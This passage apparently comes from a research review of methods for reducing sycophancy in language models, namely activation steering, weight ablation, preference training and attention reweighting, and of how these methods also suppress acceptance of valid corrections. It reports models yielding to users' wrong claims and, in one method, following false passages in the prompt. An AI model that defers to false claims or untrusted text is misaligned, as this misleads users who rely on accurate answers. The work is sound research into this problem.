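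A change that treats all hints alike could produce the Llama figures, even though they might look like partial selectivity. Suppose the scaling reduces every hint's log-odds shift from 4 to 1. A wrong answer that starts at 5% then rises to 13% instead of 74%, so the hint loses 89% of its effect. A right answer that starts at 50% rises to 73% instead of 98%, so the hint loses only 52% of its effect. In this example, right hints keep more of their effect only because right answers start out more likely.

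Steering a model away from sycophancy can also make it agree less with true statements. Buchan averaged Llama-3-8B-Instruct's activations over replies that agreed with a user and over replies that disagreed, then added the difference to the residual stream to make the model disagree more. Agreement fell by 89% on topics where the model had accepted two opposite opinions, and by 14% on true statements, such as "The Earth is round", that it had accepted about as often. A test with only false statements would have missed the drop on true statements, because the model already rejected nearly all the false ones.

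The steering direction is evidently not specific to sycophancy, although its effect depends heavily on the statement. Buchan found that the activations for sycophantic agreement and for agreement with facts lie in mostly different subspaces, but that the steering direction overlaps equally with both, so this method of steering doesn't use the difference between them.

The more readily the model accepted both sides of a topic, the more steering reduced its agreement, with a correlation of 0.88 on the original topics and 0.84 on twelve new ones. Buchan rules out differences in initial agreement as the explanation, because the two groups started at 93% and 96%. But these rates come from 20 replies per statement, too few to distinguish a probability of 98% from one of 99.99%. The same shift in log-odds could reverse the model's answer at 98% and barely affect it at 99.99%. Agreement with facts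 may survive steering because its initial probability was higher. Buchan partly acknowledges this, noting that the predictor may measure how shallow the agreement is.

Shapira and colleagues' tests of commercial models show why a low sycophancy score can mislead. For this comparison, half of the suggestions were right answers to questions that the model had got wrong. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of users' suggestions, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5, so Opus looks much less sycophantic. But it also adopted only 27% of suggestions from sources that the prompt presented as trustworthy, compared with 98% for Sonnet. This suggests that Opus is harder to correct as well as harder to mislead. It may be more confident in its first answers, which would make it resist any suggestion.

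Shapira and colleagues therefore also compared each model with and without a remedy. They used system prompts that warned against deferring to users, and in two open models they also tried steering. The remedies made the models adopt fewer answers from the trustworthy source as well as from the user, even though the system prompts mentioned only users. The two reductions correlated at 0.87 in the commercial models and 0.90 in the open ones.

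They then looked for individual weights that support sycophancy in the open models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each weight w, they estimated how much setting it to zero would raise ℓ, the loss on sycophantic replies (the negative log of the probability that the model gives them). To a first approximation, the change is −w·∂ℓ/∂w. They protected weights that mattered for ordinary factual answers and instructions, and set 1,000 of the billions of others to zero.

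This small change made the models give in to users less often, including on new questions and with new wording, and left their general performance nearly intact. But it also made them accept fewer valid corrections from reliable sources, even though the researchers had selected the weights using only cases where the models gave in to users. When they repeated the selection using only reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same, compared with 70% to 85% when they repeated the original selection with different examples. The weights involved in the two behaviours therefore overlap substantially, but far from completely.

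The experiment doesn't show that the loss is unavoidable. The examples used to protect useful weights contained no valid corrections, so the method couldn't identify the weights needed to respond to them. Adding such examples would test whether selecting weights more carefully could reduce sycophancy with less of this loss.

Training can produce the same trade-off. Ma and colleagues used direct preference optimisation to teach models to keep right answers under pressure. On fact-checking questions, the share of right answers that Llama-3.1-8B abandoned fell by 32.9 percentage points, but its rate of accepting corrections also fell, by 53.7 points for those in a reference note and 48.9 for those from the user. On obscure facts, however, the same kind of training reduced yielding by 41.9 points and raised both correction rates by about ten points.

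Bias-augmented consistency training, a method by Chua and colleagues, trains a model to respond to a hinted prompt as it would to the unhinted one. A model that did this perfectly would ignore wrong hints, but it would also ignore right ones and keep its own mistakes. The method suits hints that carry no information, such as a black square beside an option, but not a reliable source's opinion, which the model should take into account.

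### Remedies that try to keep the evidence

A developer could instead train a model both to resist pressure and to accept evidence. Ma and colleagues tried this with the same four models and four sets of questions. In 10 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, joint training reduced yielding to pressure and raised at least one of the two correction rates. It did both on all four sets for Gemma but on only one for Qwen, which was already good at resisting pressure and mostly became worse at it after training.

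They also examined why the two behaviours are hard to separate. For each behaviour, they ranked neurons and attention heads by their estimated effect on the choice between the right and the wrong answer. On questions about misconceptions, the two top-50 lists shared 32 to 45 neurons and 26 to 35 heads, depending on the model. The average changes in activation from pressure and from evidence also pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities between 0.40 and 0.84.

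Some of this similarity may come from the method. In both cases, the researchers compared a conversation with a second user message to one without. Any second message, even "Thank you", would presumably cause some of the same changes. Using a neutral second message as the baseline would show how much of the overlap is specific to revising an answer.

To separate the behaviours, Ma and colleagues removed from each steering direction its component along the other. They counted a setting as selective if yielding did not increase and both correction rates rose. The number of selective settings rose from 5 to 10 out of 36, but fell from 2 to 1 in Llama-3.1. The gains were modest, with Llama-3.1's best setting reducing yielding by 9.4 points and raising the correction rates by 4.5 and 1.5 points.

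He et al. divide the prompt into unsupported claims and information. Their method, SPAE, first asks the model to quote the parts of the prompt that put pressure on it and the parts that contain relevant information. When the model answers, SPAE reduces its attention to the pressure and increases its attention to the information. In Qwen3.5-9B, SPAE multiplies the attention weights on the pressure by 0.3 before rescaling. If the user's claim had received 20% of a head's attention, this step would leave it with about 7%.

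Their benchmark gives each question several versions. In the planet question, a user might claim that the answer is Saturn while a passage in the prompt supports Mars. The benchmark counts Mars as correct because it requires the model to follow the passage even when it is false. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B on 182 questions that it answered correctly without any added text. The last row applies the same changes in attention to randomly chosen words.

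| Method | Follows the user's wrong claim (%) | Follows a conflicting passage (%) | Right when the user is right (%) | Right when the passage is right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5 | 50.5 | 97.3 | 94.0 |
| SPAE | 6.0 | 60.2 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| Random words | 30.2 | 42.0 | 99.5 | 90.7 |

SPAE reduces users' influence and increases that of passages, and the last row shows that this depends on finding the right words. The four other models improved similarly. A system prompt explaining the difference between claims and information achieves part of this effect. When the claim and the passage came after the model's first answer, the prompt raised the gap between following passages and following users from 9 to 39 points in Qwen3.5-9B. SPAE raised it to about 57.

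SPAE separates claims from passages, though, and neither step checks whether the text is right. The conflicting passages in the benchmark support false answers, so a model with SPAE follows more false passages than before. The benchmark rewards this, and it makes sense when a developer supplies trusted documents, but it would be harmful if the passage came from an unreliable web page.

The effect on correct hints from users also remains largely untested. The model stayed accurate when the user was right, but the benchmark includes only questions that it could already answer, so no user had a mistake to correct. Since SPAE weakens an unsupported claim whether or not the claim is true, it probably makes the model less likely to accept a user's valid correction. To measure this effect, He and colleagues would need to add questions that the model gets wrong and have the user give the right answer.
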